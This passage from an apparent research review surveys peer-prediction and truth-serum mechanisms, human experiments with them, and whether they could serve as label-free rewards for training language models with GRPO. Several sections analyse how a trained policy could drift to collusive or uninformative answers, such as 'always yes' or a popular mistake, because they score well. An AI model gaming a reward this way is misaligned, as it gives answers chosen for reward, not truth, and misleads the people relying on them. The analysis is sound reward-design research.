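One remedy is to leave the other equilibria in place but make respondents earn less in them than they would by being honest. Kong and colleagues do this for yes-or-no questions. They first choose a scoring rule under which honesty earns more than any other equilibrium in which the answers depend on the signals. Then they subtract a penalty from a respondent's pay whenever all the *other* respondents give the same answer. Her own answer can't affect the penalty, so the penalty doesn't change which answer is best for her, but a group that always says "yes" incurs it every time.

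The designer must know the respondents' common prior, and one answer must be more frequent than the other. The group must also be large enough that honest respondents rarely all give the same answer. If the share of "yes" signals could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, 30 respondents are enough. With only two respondents, no rule of this kind works.

This penalty would backfire as a GRPO reward. If all 16 samples in a group gave the same wrong answer, all would receive the penalty, and subtracting the group's average reward would cancel it. If 15 gave the wrong answer and one gave the right one, only the right sample would be penalized, because it would be the only one whose peers all agreed with each other. The update would then make that sample less likely.

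Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, look for a rule that doesn't require knowing the prior. They rely on information monotonicity, which means that processing two probability distributions in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart.

Kong and Schoenebeck measure the gap between two respondents' forecasts with the Hellinger divergence:

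divergence = sum over all answers of (√first probability − √second probability)²

In the running example, the two forecasts of "yes" are 83% and 25%, and the divergence between them is about 0.38. If everyone reports "yes" for half of their "no" signals, the forecasts become 92% and 63%, and the divergence falls to 0.13. If everyone always says "yes", both forecasts are 100% and the divergence is zero. If everyone swaps "yes" and "no", the divergence stays at 0.38.

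The Disagreement Mechanism asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction. It rewards individuals for agreement and the group for disagreement between people who give different answers. Respondents who know what the others plan to do will use that knowledge to agree, which raises their individual pay but lowers the group's total. With more than three respondents, honesty pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except those in which everyone relabels the answers in the same way. Equilibria in which respondents use different strategies can pay slightly more than honesty in a small group, but this advantage disappears as the group grows.

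As a training reward, this rule would have the same problem as the penalty for unanimity. It discourages collusion by lowering the whole group's total reward, but that total doesn't affect GRPO's updates.

### Why no rule can exclude a consistent swap

In a mirror image of the running example, "no" is the answer to 60% of questions instead of "yes", and all the other figures are reversed to match. If respondents in this mirror world swap their answers, they hand in the same forms as honest respondents in the original world. A rule that uses only the forms must therefore reward both groups equally. By the same argument, respondents who swap their answers in the original world must get the same reward as honest respondents in the mirror world.

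So if honesty earned a higher reward than swapping in one world, the reverse would be true in the other, and a designer who doesn't know which world applies can't prevent this. Kong and Schoenebeck's proof covers any number of possible answers and any way of relabelling them, even if respondents also submit predictions.

A designer with a little outside knowledge, such as that "yes" is the more common signal, can see from the totals that a group has swapped. The original peer-prediction method uses the full prior, so swapping earns slightly less than honesty under it in the table above. Kong and Schoenebeck consider swaps unnatural and risky for people, because everyone must coordinate on the same relabelling and anyone left out would spoil it.

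### Payments that resist collusion

In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2014) try to remove the dishonest equilibria. In their example, clients rate a plumber, who is good with probability 80%. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of clients and bad ones satisfy 15%. A scheme that pays $1.54 when two good ratings match and $2.62 when two bad ratings match makes honesty an equilibrium. Honest clients earn about $1.40 on average, but if all clients always give bad ratings, each earns $2.62.

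They noticed that even a good plumber has some unhappy clients, so honest ratings are seldom unanimous. Their scheme compares each rating with at least three others and pays the full reward only if exactly one of them disagrees with it. Someone who contradicts a unanimous group gets a tiny payment. If everybody always complains, nobody earns anything, so each client would do better to write a good review and collect the tiny payment. Honesty is then the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same fixed strategy.

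This again requires the designer to know the prior, and more sophisticated groups can get around it. If members can take different roles, with some always praising and others always complaining, dishonest equilibria exist under any rule. The designer can still choose a rule that gives at least some members smaller rewards in these equilibria than they would get if everyone were honest. If respondents can talk after seeing their signals, no rule can make honesty strictly better, because each already knows what the others will report.

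Larger coalitions are also harder to deter. When more than half of the respondents collude, no payments can make honesty each colluder's best choice regardless of what the other colluders do. Jurca and Faltings simulated 5,000 random settings and found that preventing collusion costs almost nothing extra when fewer than a third of respondents collude. Above a third, the payments needed rise exponentially.

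A reward that resists collusion can still fail to reward a correct minority answer. If six samples answer the lily puzzle with 24, which is wrong, and four with 47, which is correct, no sample agrees with all but one of the others, so all ten earn zero. If nine say 24 and one says 47, the nine wrong samples get the full reward.

### Checking some answers against the truth

A designer who can verify a few answers can use spot checks instead, which is simpler. Lehmann points out that if respondents don't mind the effort of answering well, any chance that an answer will be verified makes honesty their best strategy, whatever the others do. If they do mind, the designer has to check often enough to make the effort worthwhile.

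Gao and colleagues compare two ways to use spot checks. In both, the designer scores a random share of the answers against a trusted evaluator. For the remaining answers, the designer either pays a flat amount or uses peer prediction. Gao and colleagues prove that using peer prediction doesn't reduce the number of checks needed.

In the running example, suppose that careful work costs 0.05 per question, that the checks use the rule that subtracts agreement on different questions, and that the trusted evaluator's answers match honest ones as often as a peer's do. A checked answer earns 0.28 on average if it is honest and 0 if it follows the word count. If the designer checks a fraction p of answers and pays a flat amount for the rest, honest work is worthwhile when 0.28p is more than 0.05, so the designer has to check about 18% of answers.

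If he scores the unchecked answers by the same rule against a peer, an honest group earns 0.28 − 0.05 = 0.23 per question however many answers he checks. A group that counts words earns 0.50(1 − p), where p is the fraction he checks. The honest equilibrium pays more only when he checks more than 54% of the answers, because the checks have to outweigh what the peer payments add for coordinating on the word count.

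The theorem covers output agreement, the rules that compare many questions and the robust versions of the Bayesian truth serum. Its standard is demanding because honesty has to be the equilibrium with the highest reward. Peer prediction needs no checks if honesty only has to be one equilibrium among several.

In GRPO, a model learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every answer, so adding spot checks to such a reward amounts to ordinary training with gold labels on the checked questions. This training can improve answers to unchecked questions only because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

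### Respondents who learn by trial and error

So far, the respondents have worked out their best strategy from what they believe about the others. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) instead studies two learners who answer a long series of yes-or-no questions and adjust their strategies based on past rewards. In each round, learners can answer honestly, give the opposite answer, or say "yes" or "no" regardless of their true answer. The reward rule is a sequential version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's that subtracts 1 when the learner's answer matches the peer's answer to the previous question.

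Economists often require only that a learner have no regret, meaning that in the long run it does about as well on average as it would have with the best single strategy. Feng and colleagues prove that for any rule that looks back over a fixed number of rounds, some no-regret learners never become honest. For example, two learners could follow a prearranged sequence of answers that ignores the questions.

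They show that if both learners keep a running total of what each of the four strategies would have earned and choose mostly by those totals, then with probability 1 they eventually both settle on honesty or both settle on swapping. For example, a learner might pick each strategy with a probability proportional to e^(β × total), where β is a fixed number.

The proof tracks each strategy's total payment. A learner who always says "yes" gains 1 whenever the peer says "yes" and loses 1 in the next round, so the total stays between −1 and 1. The totals for honesty and swapping are opposites, so at any point at least one of them is zero or higher, and constant answers can't come to dominate. If one learner is mostly honest and the other mostly swaps, both lose, and eventually one of them changes. Once both favour the same strategy, its total keeps growing, so they choose it more often. In the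 running example, the total grows by an average of 0.28 per round.

Because the rule treats the two labels alike, learners who start with no preference should end up swapping the labels about half the time. With more than two learners, the theorem applies to each pair separately, and different pairs may settle on different strategies.

The theorem applies only to questions with two possible answers, and only when agreement on either answer is more common than either kind of disagreement. After a reader found a gap in the original proof, a revision added the condition that learners must abandon losing strategies quickly enough. The simulations add little support, because they drew signals that violate the theorem's assumptions and counted agreement on a constant answer as convergence. The learners also had no way to use a shared cue such as the word count, so the result doesn't show that they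 would ignore one.

### Why samples from one policy are a special case

Samples from one policy can't change strategy separately, because they all come from the same parameters. Under output agreement, the running example reaches its tipping point towards "always yes" when a third of the "no" signals turn into "yes". Among people, many respondents would have to change at about the same time, and each would risk losing money if the others didn't follow. With a policy, no agreement is needed, because if training on other questions makes it somewhat more likely to say "yes", every sample shifts together. Past the tipping point, "yes" earns more reward even where the model's evidence points to "no", and further updates move the policy to "always yes".

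The closest human case to a policy trained with GRPO is one person running many accounts. Jurca and Faltings note that if she controls all of them, no payment rule can keep her honest, since she will choose whatever reports bring in the most money overall. GRPO differs in that it subtracts the group's average reward, so the policy gains nothing from a strategy that raises every sample's reward equally. The higher reward for "always yes" therefore doesn't by itself move the policy toward that strategy, but making honesty the highest-reward equilibrium doesn't move it toward honesty either. Training favors answers that score higher than others in the same group, so the outcome depends on how far the policy can drift before dishonest answers start to score higher.

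A swap is probably less of a danger for a language model than for learners who start with no preference, because a trained model already uses "yes" to mean yes and so starts much closer to honesty than to a consistent swap. Shared cues are harder to dismiss. All the samples answer the same question and come from the same parameters, so anything that leads one sample to a shortcut is likely to lead others to it.

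If the policy ends up giving a single answer, a rule that scores only the policy's own answers can't make it change that answer, but reports from an independent source could. Jurca and Faltings prove that one honest outside report is enough, in principle, to keep someone who controls all the other accounts honest. However, this requires the designer to know the prior and make very large payments.

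## What have experiments with people shown?

The surprisingly popular rule has corrected many common mistakes about facts, but it has barely improved forecasts. Whether payments make people more honest is less clear. Most experiments told participants that honesty would earn them more, which could have changed their answers regardless of the payment formula. In one large experiment where participants could respond to the actual payments, they were less honest than participants who earned a fixed amount.

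### Facts, medical images and art prices

Prelec and colleagues compared the rule with majority vote in seven studies with 490 two-choice questions. Participants answered the questions and predicted how others would answer. Three groups of 51, 32 and 33 people at MIT and Princeton judged whether the largest city in each US state was its capital. Another 39 people, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, answered 80 true-or-false trivia questions. Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether skin lesions in 80 images were benign or malignant, and 20 MIT students and 20 art professionals judged whether each of 90 artworks was worth more than $30,000.

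Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. Where respondents had also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. (The paper counts 290 such questions, although the three studies it lists as asking about confidence had only 210 between them.)

The gain depended on the kind of question. The rule made 48% fewer errors than majority vote on state capitals, but only 14% fewer on trivia. The trivia respondents were poor at anticipating disagreement. On 81% of their questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of questions in the other studies. When predictions are close to 50%, the rule nearly always picks the majority answer.

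The art study shows how a majority can be wrong even when its members have useful information. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had about a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Expensive works are rare, so people who don't recognise a work sensibly assume it is cheap. A vote counts that shared assumption once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule removed this bias by reducing the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

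These question sets contained an unusual number of questions that people often get wrong. Every question in the capitals study named the largest city, which is the tempting answer. For the trivia study, the researchers used pilot surveys to pick questions so that the majority was wrong on about half. If the final survey matched the pilots, the majority missed about 40 questions and the rule missed about five or six fewer. When the majority is usually right, the rule has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that it could overturn.

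Lehmann adds that the individual respondents did little better than chance, and that forecasting researchers have stronger baselines than majority vote. He reports that Wilkening and colleagues (2022) replicated the original results, but that in their own study the rule was not significantly better than majority or confidence-weighted voting. Such comparisons need many questions. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues where the rule was better, a study with 50 questions and 30 respondents detected its advantage only 40% of the time.

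### Forecasts of games and elections

A forecast is a harder test because nobody can know the answer yet. Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, hired 100 people a week to predict all 256 regular-season games in the US professional football league. They looked only at the roughly 18 people a week who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", because this group's accuracy was closest to that of media experts.

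The rule predicted 170 games correctly, against 172.5 for the majority vote of the same people, with ties counting as half. The researchers had first counted 174 for the rule, but they found a coding error and corrected the total in their *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method"*. The rule was right on 41 games where the vote was wrong or tied, and wrong on 39 where the vote was right. In one game, 22% of the group picked the Cleveland Browns, more than the average prediction of 20%, so the rule chose the Browns, who lost.

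Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three more forecasting studies and registered their plans in advance. They gave respondents a quiz to find out who really knew the subject. The table shows the share of correct forecasts:

| Forecasts | Respondents | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote | Surprisingly popular rule |
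|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | Students with top quiz scores | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races | All online workers | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| 110 US election races | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| 110 US election races | Workers with perfect quiz scores | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly members of online fan forums | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

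The rule came first in all three groups with proven knowledge, but it beat majority vote by only 2.5 football games, 3.5 election races and 6.5 basketball games. Among people who merely called themselves experts on politics, it did worse than majority vote. FiveThirtyEight's statistical forecasts beat the rule in every study.

One likely reason for the difference between facts and forecasts is that a person who knows Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania has decisive evidence and can see why others lack it. Nobody has such evidence about next Sunday's game. An unsolved mathematics problem is closer to the capitals question because a correct derivation settles it, but the rule still works only if respondents can predict the popular mistake.

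### Rankings

Hosseini and colleagues tested the rule on rankings of four items. They asked 720 online workers to compare countries by population, films by box-office income and paintings by auction price, with 60 questions in all. Some workers gave only their top choice and others a full ranking. The researchers also varied whether workers had to predict the others' answers, and in how much detail.

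The votes alone put the wrong item on top roughly 75% of the time, which is about as accurate as guessing, and the predictions alone did no better. Combining the two produced far fewer errors. When workers gave full rankings for both their votes and their predictions, the method recovered the correct ranking better than six standard voting rules applied to three times as many votes. This held in all three subjects, but the method was better at identifying the top item only for countries and films. Asking for more detailed predictions improved accuracy more than asking for more detailed votes.

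The method did use known answers to 15 questions. Workers predicted rankings, so Hosseini and colleagues needed two numbers to convert these into percentages, and they chose the values that worked best on those 15 questions. They set aside the other 45 for testing, but a footnote gives average errors over all 60, which would include the questions used for tuning.

### A peer-prediction game

Unlike in these studies, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested whether a payment changes what people report. Their paper, *Trick or Treat* (2014), used a game about Halloween sweets. The computer picks one of two types of house at random. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at one type and 70% at the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each player privately receives one sweet from the house, then claims to have received either an M&M or a gummy bear. The player's payment depends on what the other players claim.

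Workers on Mechanical Turk played in fixed groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds, and after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims. Each earned $1 plus her average payoff per round. The researchers tried four payment rules, all of which made honesty an equilibrium, and analysed about 100 games with each:

| Payment rule | Payoff if all are honest | Payoff if all claim the same sweet | Games that settled on uninformative claims | Games that settled on honesty |
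|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | 0.91 | 1.50 or 1.20 | About 46% on "M&M's" | 5% |
| Both matches pay the same | 0.98 | 1.50 | 36% on "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
| Unanimity is not an equilibrium | 0.90 | 0.80 | 11% on random claims, under 5% on a fixed three-to-one split | None |
| Unanimity pays very little | 0.50 | 0.15 | Under 2% on "M&M's" | None |

The last two rules apply Jurca and Faltings's idea that payments should not reward a unanimous group. They stopped groups from settling on one answer but didn't make players honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players made claims that had little to do with their sweets, perhaps because they couldn't find a good strategy.

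For comparison, 411 people played alone for a fixed payoff of 0.90 per round, and two thirds of them were honest throughout. Under the first, third and fourth rules, only 15% to 20% of players were honest throughout. These individual rates are fairer to compare than the rates in the last column of the table, where a game counts as honest only if every player in it is. Even if two thirds of players were honest, only about 30% of random groups of three would be entirely honest.

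The second rule is output agreement, and its results match the tipping points described earlier. Gummy bears are slightly more common overall (55%). If everyone is honest, a player with an M&M expects another player to claim gummy bears 41% of the time. Once more than 15% of players with M&M's claim gummy bears, that chance passes 50% and she does better by claiming gummy bears too. For players with gummy bears to do better by claiming M&M's, more than 25% of them must already be doing so. Nearly all the players who began honestly and then switched moved to "gummy bears", and some explained afterwards that they had noticed it was the more likely sweet.

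Two features of the game made honesty look worse than it might elsewhere. Reporting the sweet truthfully took no effort, so a fixed payment gave nobody a reason to be careless. Playing repeatedly with the same people also made it easier for players to coordinate. The comparison group was paid differently, but its members also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims.

### Telling people that honesty pays

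Experiments on the Bayesian truth serum have had more encouraging results. Weaver and Prelec ran five. In the first four, participants said which names and terms they recognised from a list that included made-up ones. Those paid according to the serum claimed to recognise fewer made-up items than those paid a flat fee. Some participants also earned a small amount for every item they said they recognised. This led people on the flat fee to exaggerate, but had almost no effect on those paid according to the serum. The serum also worked better than asking people to take a solemn oath.

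In the fifth experiment, people making real choices donated 44% of their earnings. In a hypothetical version, people said they would donate 77% without the Bayesian truth serum and 47% with it.

In all but one of these experiments, Weaver and Prelec told participants that honest answers would maximise their scores, without explaining how the scores worked. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and compares it to telling people they are connected to a lie detector. It can work even if the researchers never calculate a score. Lehmann concludes that telling participants this does make their reports more accurate, but that such experiments provide no evidence about the serum itself. The statement may also be false, since honest answers maximise scores only if the other respondents are honest and the serum's assumptions hold.

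In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) had participants flip coins and roll dice, so they knew what honest answers would look like overall. Participants earned more for reporting heads or high numbers. One group read that an algorithm from MIT would score the truthfulness of their answers and that the top third would get a bonus. A second group read the same message and also saw its scores after each report. A control group got neither the message nor the scores. According to Lehmann, the message reduced exaggeration, and showing the scores added little.

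The proof that the Bayesian truth serum rewards honesty doesn't apply to this coin-flip task. Everyone knows how often a fair coin lands heads, so a person learns nothing from her own result about what others will report, and the serum gives her no strict incentive to be honest. If the message made people more honest, the scoring formula can't be the reason.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about ten questionable research practices. They told one group that the serum would reward truthful answers and gave them a link to Prelec's 2004 paper. The payments went to charity because the survey was anonymous. Admissions were slightly higher in this group than in the control group, and the difference was larger for practices that respondents considered harder to defend. Nobody could check the answers, so the researchers had to treat more admissions as a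 sign of honesty. Lehmann also points out that the survey asked how many offenders would deny what they had done. The serum's guarantee requires everyone else to be honest, so the researchers already expected one of its conditions to fail.

Other results that Lehmann reviews are mixed:

- In a study of donations to public goods by Barrage and Lee (2010), 40% of participants voted to donate when the vote was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. Telling people about the serum reduced the hypothetical figure to 66%, about as much as simply warning them that people tend to overstate their generosity.
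- *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tried 14 ways to motivate online workers, including payments for agreement, fines and personal appeals. Workers who read a description of the serum rated content more accurately than those paid by a proper scoring rule.
- Baillon and colleagues (2022) found that the serum made no difference to answers about health, well-being and language knowledge, though it slightly reduced people's tendency to accept a preselected answer.

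### When people respond to the payment itself

A few experiments come closer to testing a payment rule. In the third of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants got no explanation but saw their scores change after each answer. As the survey went on, they claimed to recognise fewer made-up items, which suggests they learned from the scores.

Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016) used a version of the peer truth serum, which gives larger rewards for matches on rarer answers, in a real class where students graded one another's work. Timko and colleagues (2023) used the rule to collect self-reported information from online workers. Both teams explained the rule's basic features to one group. Lehmann reports a small but statistically significant improvement in data quality in each study, though he doubts that the participants understood how the rule worked.

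Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) fully explained to participants how they would be paid, without hinting that honesty was the best strategy. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of coloured marbles the experimenters had chosen. They could do extra unpaid work to see a marble from the chosen box before answering. One group earned a flat fee, another bet on the true answer, and a third bet on other participants' answers. Those who bet on others' answers did more of the extra work than the flat-fee group but less than those who bet on the truth, and the extra work made answers more accurate. But a separate experiment with a very similar rule, the Bayesian market, found no effect on honesty.

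Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and concludes that the evidence for their effect on truth-telling is limited and generally weak. He says he can't yet recommend them for science, policy or business. He mainly blames their complexity, because a payment rule can't influence people's answers if they don't understand how those answers affect their pay. Many studies also changed the incentives by giving a fixed bonus to the highest scorers, as Frank and colleagues did. He therefore wants simpler rules, tested against just asking people for their answers.

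But better understanding might not be enough. In the Halloween game, 79% of the people who attempted a quiz on the rules passed, and those who passed then coordinated on uninformative answers. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities without comparing people's answers. When they gave participants clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were wrong, even though the participants knew the correct probability.

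### Does a model need to understand the payment?

Lehmann's explanation doesn't carry over to a model trained with GRPO. The algorithm makes samples with above-average rewards more likely, whether or not the model could explain the formula. A payment rule that people find too confusing to follow could therefore still change a model's answers. Experiments that relied on telling people that honest answers earn more also provide little evidence about training, because the statement itself, rather than the payment rule, influenced people's answers. A developer could put such a statement in a prompt, but that would test the prompt rather than the reward.

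The closest human evidence, from people who learned from repeated payments, is mixed. Weaver and Prelec's participants became more honest. Feedback made little difference in the coin and dice experiment, and most players of the Halloween game either stopped being honest or never were.

Some of the behavior in that game would probably not occur under GRPO. With the first payment rule, the tipping points were 19% towards "gummy bears" and 21% towards "M&M's", so differences in pay between the two claims gave players no particular reason to choose M&M's. Players probably chose M&M's because a group earned the most when everyone in it claimed M&M's. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so this advantage would not affect the update. The drift under the second rule is more worrying for training, because it only requires two answers in the same round to pay differently.

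Most people in the Halloween game were honest without any incentive, so a payment rule had to do better than a flat fee. But a model learns nothing from a flat reward, so a new reward has to beat majority vote.

Training changes a model's answers as well as its honesty. A person who gets a low score for an honest mistake can go on believing it, but a model that repeatedly gets low rewards for an answer becomes less likely to give it. This helps if the rewards favour the correct answer, but if they favour a popular mistake, the model learns to repeat it.

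## Do language-model samples meet the conditions?

Samples from one model meet some of the conditions better than people do, but they often lack the most important one, a correct minority that predicts it will be outvoted. In experiments without training, the surprisingly popular rule has chosen answers about as well as majority vote. The methods that beat majority vote use other information, such as how often different models agree across many questions.

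### What stands in for each assumption

The theorem behind the surprisingly popular rule assumes that respondents have private signals. People have different signals because they have learned different things, but ten samples from a language model share the same parameters and prompt and differ only in their random draws. The closest thing to a private signal is the reasoning that a sample writes before it answers. This reasoning can influence a forecast of the other samples' answers if the forecast is part of the same response, but forecasts generated from a separate prompt have no connection to individual votes.

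The signal also has to carry evidence about the truth. How often a model answers 47 to the lily puzzle depends on its parameters, and drawing more samples adds no information about the lake. For a single model, the condition therefore makes sense only across questions. Among questions that look alike to the model, the model must give an answer more often when that answer is right than when it is wrong.

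Samples easily meet two other conditions. They share a prior because they share parameters, whereas people often start from very different beliefs. A developer who can afford the computing can also draw as many samples as the theorem requires.

The rule also requires a sample's answer to change its forecast. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave four models everyday dilemmas with two options, told them which option they had chosen, and asked what percentage of the public would agree. One dilemma was whether to write a term paper alone or in a group. Claude 3 Opus forecast that 60% of people would prefer working alone when assigned that option, and 40% when assigned the group. For Llama 2 the two forecasts were 60% and 49%, and for GPT-4 they were almost identical. Each model's forecasts shifted significantly in three of the four dilemmas. These are old models,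 and the forecasts were about the public rather than other samples.

A shift alone is not enough. Suppose the six samples that answer 24 predict a 60% share for 24, and the four that answer 47 predict a 40% share for 24, like Claude's forecasts. The average forecast for 24 is then 52%, below its actual share of 60%, so the wrong answer is surprisingly popular. For 47 to win, the samples that give it must predict that most others will answer 24. This could happen if their reasoning mentions that 24 is the tempting answer.

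There may also be no minority answer. When Choi and colleagues let the models choose freely, GPT-4 preferred to work alone for all 40 of the student characters it played, and most of the other results were just as one-sided. No rule can recover a minority answer from a vote of 40 to 0, though the researchers had turned off random sampling, which makes disagreement rarer.

### When every prediction is exact

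Under its formula, the Bayesian truth serum gives every sample a score of zero if all samples predict the group's shares exactly. The ratio of each answer's actual share to its mean predicted share is then 1, so every information score is log 1 = 0, and the prediction scores are also zero. In the lily puzzle, if all ten samples predict 60% for 24 and 40% for 47, the four correct samples earn the same reward as the six wrong ones, which gives GRPO no learning signal.

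The Bayesian truth serum therefore depends on the model being somewhat uncertain, when it produces one sample, about how the other samples will answer. The theorem's ideal respondents have a useful form of this uncertainty because they don't know which world they are in. A model that can perfectly predict its own distribution of answers has no such uncertainty, even if it can't tell which answer is right.

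Results close to this limit are fragile. Suppose all ten samples make the same forecast, so their prediction scores are equal. If they predict 61% for 24, the correct samples score slightly higher than the wrong ones. If they predict 59%, the wrong samples score slightly higher. GRPO turns either tiny gap into full-sized advantages, +1.22 for each correct sample in the first case and +0.82 for each wrong one in the second.

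Chance can have the same effect. If the policy answers 24 with 60% probability and every sample predicts exactly that, the actual share still varies from group to group. In groups of ten, 24 exceeds its predicted share about 38% of the time, 47 exceeds its own about 37% of the time, and otherwise both match their predictions. The reward therefore pushes the model toward 47 almost as often as toward 24.

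Models do not predict themselves this well without training. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models asked about their own hypothetical behaviour did about as well as always guessing the most common behaviour would. Training on 30,000 examples made them clearly better, including on new data sets. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several such studies and concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict other models. The serum also rewards accurate forecasts, so training on it could bring a model closer to the point where the information score disappears. A developer can watch for this because, as Mytsyk and colleagues note, the predicted percentages can be compared directly with the group's actual shares.

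An older method, *Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019), has the same limit. It combines classifiers, which sort inputs into categories but can't forecast each other's answers. Luo and Liu therefore trained a second model for each classifier to predict what share of the others would agree with it, and then chose the surprisingly popular category. If these models predicted every share exactly, no category would be surprisingly popular, so the method works only if their errors favour the correct category. Luo and Liu also trained a model to recognise when the majority was wrong, but this requires labels. They reported improvements over majority vote on 12 data sets.

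### Five models and five voting rules

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the surprisingly popular rule on language models in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They tested five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, on four sets of questions with two possible answers. They used 100 questions each from BoolQ, which tests facts; Com2Sense, which tests common sense; and Predict-the-Future, which asks about events that happened after the models' training data ended. The fourth set was 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems.

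For each question, the researchers drew 25 samples per model at each of two temperatures, the setting that controls how random the samples are. They compared five ways of choosing an answer:

- majority vote
- the single answer with the highest stated confidence
- a vote weighted by stated confidence
- a vote weighted by how popular each answer was expected to be
- the surprisingly popular rule

The table averages their results for single-model groups at the higher temperature. Com2Sense covers four of the models.

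| Questions | One sample | Majority | Highest confidence | Confidence-weighted | Popularity-weighted | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 72% | 74% | 72% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| Com2Sense | 64% | 46% | 48% | 46% | 44% | 50% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 20% | 19% | 16% | 16% | 19% | 19% |
| Predict-the-Future | 51% | 50% | 52% | 51% | 49% | 50% |

No rule consistently beat a single sample. Pooling all five models, for 125 votes per question, didn't produce a consistent winner either.

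The Com2Sense results look odd. Voting can lower accuracy this much only if many wrong answers win narrowly, and those wins should be easy to overturn. Yet only 1.5% of the winning answers changed when the researchers changed the temperature. Differences in how they processed the responses may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

The experiment is also a weak test of the theory. The researchers asked for votes and forecasts in separate prompts, so within one model, a sample's forecast could not depend on its vote. They also asked what percentage of "language models" would say yes, but the votes came from 25 samples of the same model. If a model nearly always gives the same answer but predicts only 70% for it, that answer is surprisingly popular whether it is right or wrong. This would explain why the rule so often gave the same result as majority vote.

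Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that models rarely contain an expert minority that foresees the majority's mistake. Separate prompts can't show whether this is true of samples from one model. The pooled groups of five models are a better test, because one model could know the answer and expect the other four to miss it. The rule had no reliable advantage in those groups.

The researchers also found that the models' forecasts closely matched the actual votes, while their confidence was a weak indicator of whether they were right. Under the serum, forecasts this accurate would bring the group closer to the limit at which the minority gains nothing.

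### What an 80% score for the reversed rule shows

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also reversed the surprisingly popular rule, choosing the answer that got fewer votes than predicted. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the reversed rule was right 80% of the time. They take this as a sign that surprisingly popular answers tend to be wrong on these questions.

But the makers of the exam selected questions that leading models had failed. The paper reports an ordinary accuracy of 5.7% on this set, where random guessing would give 50%. Almost any rule that does badly on such questions would look good if its answers were reversed.

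With 35 questions, 5.7% is two right answers and 80% is 28. If 5.7% is the majority vote's score, choosing the opposite of the majority would get 33 questions right (94%) without using any forecasts, which is better than the reversed rule's 28. Unless there were ties, the normal surprisingly popular rule must have been right on the other seven questions (20%), five more than the majority vote. The forecasts would then have helped a little, though the rule was still wrong on most questions.

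The published figures don't settle the matter. No individual model scored as low as 5.7%, with single samples or by majority vote, so the number may come from the pooled group. According to an appendix, the rule brings large gains on this set, which contradicts the main text. The paper also reports that the reversed rule did no better than chance on the other sets. This can't be right for individual models on BoolQ, because the normal rule scored between 60% and 82%, so its reverse should score between 18% and 40%.

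Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, warned that simply flipping answers can look impressive on questions that models usually miss. His own method borrows from the peer truth serum, which pays more for matches on rare answers. It scores each possible response by a ratio:

score = probability of the response after the question / probability of the response after a bare question mark

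The probability in the denominator serves as the public distribution R. When asked which Dutch city houses the government, a model may lean towards Amsterdam partly because Amsterdam is a common answer to questions about cities. Dividing by each answer's general probability raises the score of The Hague, the correct answer, relative to Amsterdam.

Goel tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to provoke popular misconceptions. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, choosing the response with the highest ratio instead of the most probable one raised accuracy from 34% to 58%. To check that the method did more than flip answers, he also tried two ordinary common-sense tests, where accuracy improved or stayed about the same. The method did badly when the best response was a stock phrase. In a category of questions about misinformation, where "I have no comment" was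 often the right choice, accuracy fell from 75% to 8%.

These models are now old, but *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports the same bias in several models, including the somewhat newer Llama 3.1.

### Why more models may repeat the same mistake

Pooling several models should help if they make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that on 53% of the MATH questions that more than one model missed, the models gave the same wrong answer, even though competition mathematics offers many ways to be wrong.

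Wrong samples from a single model also cluster. The researchers drew 200 samples per problem and examined problems where the most frequent answer was wrong. Depending on the model, that answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong responses on MATH and 20% to 63% on AIME. In majority-vote training, the "lucky hits" that Zuo and colleagues described require scattered errors. When most wrong samples give the same answer and it becomes the pseudo-label, training rewards all of those samples.

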